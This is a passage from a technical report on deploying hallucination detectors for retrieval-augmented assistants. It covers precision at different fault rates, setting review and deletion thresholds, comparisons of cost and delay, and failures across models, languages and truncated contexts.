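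If $\pi$ is the share of faulty answers in a service, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 answers, keeping recall and the false-alarm rate fixed.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Faults flagged | Clean answers flagged | Faults missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 287 | 39 | 63 | 88% |
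| 20% | 164 | 48 | 36 | 77% |
| 5% | 41 | 57 | 9 | 42% |
| 1% | 8 | 59 | 2 | 12% |

At 5%, more than half of the flagged answers are clean. Highlighting might still be worthwhile, since a reader can dismiss a mistaken highlight. Automatic deletion would be hard to justify, because it would damage 57 clean answers to improve at most 41 faulty ones.

The detector's performance also varies by task. On RAGTruth's questions alone, which most resemble the work of a RAG assistant, its recall is 67.5% and its false-alarm rate works out at 3.9%. If 5% of answers were faulty, it would flag 34 faults and 37 clean answers per thousand, and miss 16 faults. Compared with the average across tasks, precision would be a little higher, at 48%, but the detector would miss almost twice as many faults.

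RAGTruth's missing labels affect these estimates too. Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many faulty answers in the test set as the original annotators had. So some of the 105 false alarms were probably real faults, and the detector probably missed more faults than the table shows. An operator needs labels from their own system to know how many false alarms and missed faults it produces.

### Setting thresholds by type

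Bouke recommends choosing a threshold from the cost of review and the share of faults in real traffic. For flags that go to a person, the calculation is short. Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one flag, $m$ the cost of missing a real fault, and $p$ the probability that the passage is at fault. If reviewers reliably recognise faults, a flag is worth sending when

$$p\,m>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{m}$$

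Suppose a review takes two minutes, and the shop estimates that a missed contradiction takes up 40 minutes of staff time on average and a missed unsupported addition takes up four. The shop should then review possible contradictions above a probability of 5%, but possible additions only above 50%. A program can do the first search for fabricated references with almost no staff time, so the shop could check every reference without a threshold.

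Automatic deletion needs a different rule because it takes no reviewer time but can remove sound text. If $d$ is the harm of a wrong deletion and $m$ is the harm of leaving an error in place, the system should delete a flagged passage when the probability that it is wrong exceeds $d/(d+m)$. This threshold is 50% when losing a correct detail would do as much harm as keeping a wrong one.

A detector's score is often not a true probability, so the team has to check it against labelled examples. They can run the detector on recent answers, group the flags by predicted type and score, and have people judge a sample from each group. If 8% of the flagged contradictions scoring 0.2–0.3 are real, that group is worth reviewing under the shop's 5% rule. The team should then test the thresholds on a second sample, because the ones that did best on the first will look better than they are.

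Measuring missed faults takes much more labelling. In the 5% example, only about 1% of the unflagged answers are faulty, so 500 of them would contain around five faults, too few to estimate recall precisely, let alone for each of the three types. Inserting errors of each type into correct answers would provide more cases, though real faults may be harder to find than inserted ones. The team should also label some random unflagged answers to look for kinds of fault it hadn't thought to insert.

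A detector that returns only a list of passages has no score to adjust. An operator could run it several times and keep the passages that appear in most runs, but this takes several times as much compute. Lowering the threshold is also a poor way to catch the contradictions missed in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, which probably need a separate check of numbers and names. The best version of Bouke's detector ranks invented content and evident conflicts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.777, so a shared threshold may work better there.

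### Cost and delay

The three main approaches differ widely in delay and cost.

| Method | Delay for one answer | Cost of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (larger LettuceDetect) | 0.08 seconds | About 80 seconds on one GPU |
| Reasoning detector (*SOPO*) | Probably about 8 seconds | About 250 seconds, 32 answers at a time |
| Claim-by-claim checking (RT4CHART) | At least three model calls in sequence | $10.40 with GPT-4o mini |

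The *SOPO* figures are based on the assumption that the paper's reported latency is total time divided by the number of answers. If that is right, the reasoning detector is around a hundred times slower than the encoder for one waiting user, but only about three times slower for a large batch. These ratios are rough because the two were timed on different setups.

Yu and colleagues don't report how much delay RT4CHART adds. In their free-trial example, five claims and three chunks of context require 15 comparisons, followed by five checks against the full context. With the call that splits the answer into claims, that makes 21 model calls if the system runs each separately. Many can run at the same time, but the system has to split the answer first, then check the chunks, then check the full context.

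A detector trained for the task can need much less computation than a general model. Bouke compared detectors on the same RAGTruth sentences. A general model with 14 billion parameters, used as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.853 and needed about 20,400 billion arithmetic operations per sentence. MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker, reached 0.831 with 717 billion. The lightest version of Bouke's method needed 429 billion, but its AUROC was 0.717. A team that can't run a trained checker might accept the lower AUROC, but MiniCheck looks like the better choice for most others.

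Human review can cost more than any of the automatic checks. At the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, and two minutes per flag, reviewing the 98 flagged answers in the 5% example would cost about $82. Running claim-by-claim checks on those 98 first would cost about $1, and would save money if it correctly dismissed at least two false alarms. But the second check might also dismiss real faults, and it can't recover the nine that the first detector missed.

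### Failures in use

**New models and material.** A detector's error rates can change when the answers come from a new model or concern a new subject. The *SOPO* detector has a balanced accuracy of about 88% on RAGTruth, but an average of 75.9% on the rest of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty answers flagged and the share of clean answers left alone. If the detector were right on 76% of both faulty and clean answers, and 5% of a service's answers were faulty, only 14% of the answers it flagged would be faulty.

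An operator should label a fresh sample after changing the answering model, because a sudden rise in flags could mean either that the new model makes more mistakes or that it writes in a style that is new to the detector.

**Other languages.** Thoresen and Smart trained detectors for Danish and German, which had token-level F1 scores of 0.869 and 0.863 on inserted errors. Yet the Danish detector flagged 52% of one small model's answers, while the German one flagged 17%. The test with inserted errors can't show how much of that gap comes from false alarms on natural answers.

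Thoresen and Smart point out that tokenizers often split words from less common languages into more pieces, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false flag. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, 10% of clean 20-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 18% of clean 40-token answers. Each language therefore needs its own threshold and labelled sample.

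Cutting off long documents can cause false alarms. Bouke limited contexts to 1,800 tokens, which shortened roughly a quarter of the cases in RAGBench, a question-answering benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter judge's AUROC was 0.714 on RAGBench and 0.853 on RAGTruth. Truncation may explain only part of this gap, because the two datasets' questions and labels also differ. Software should record whenever it shortens a context and mark the affected claims as unchecked.

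A detector can't tell when a source is wrong or outdated, so automatic correction can introduce errors. If a shop has extended its returns window from 30 to 60 days without updating its policy page, a rewriting step will change a correct answer of 60 days back to 30. Several contradictions with the same document are a reason to check it before changing more answers. Showing readers the source and its date would also help them notice an old policy.

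*SOPO* warns that users may rely too heavily on a detector, and Bouke warns that flags may lead people to stop checking. Neither tests this with users. In the 5% example, an answer without flags has about a 1% chance of containing a fault, so some extra trust in unflagged answers is reasonable.

Unmarked text in a flagged answer deserves less trust. The *SOPO* detector finds only 59.8% of the faulty characters in RAGTruth, so an answer with one highlighted error may well contain another that isn't highlighted. A reader who corrects the "60" could easily accept "Section 9" because it seems to have passed a check. An interface should therefore avoid labels such as "verified" for unmarked text, and should invite readers to check the whole answer when any part is flagged.
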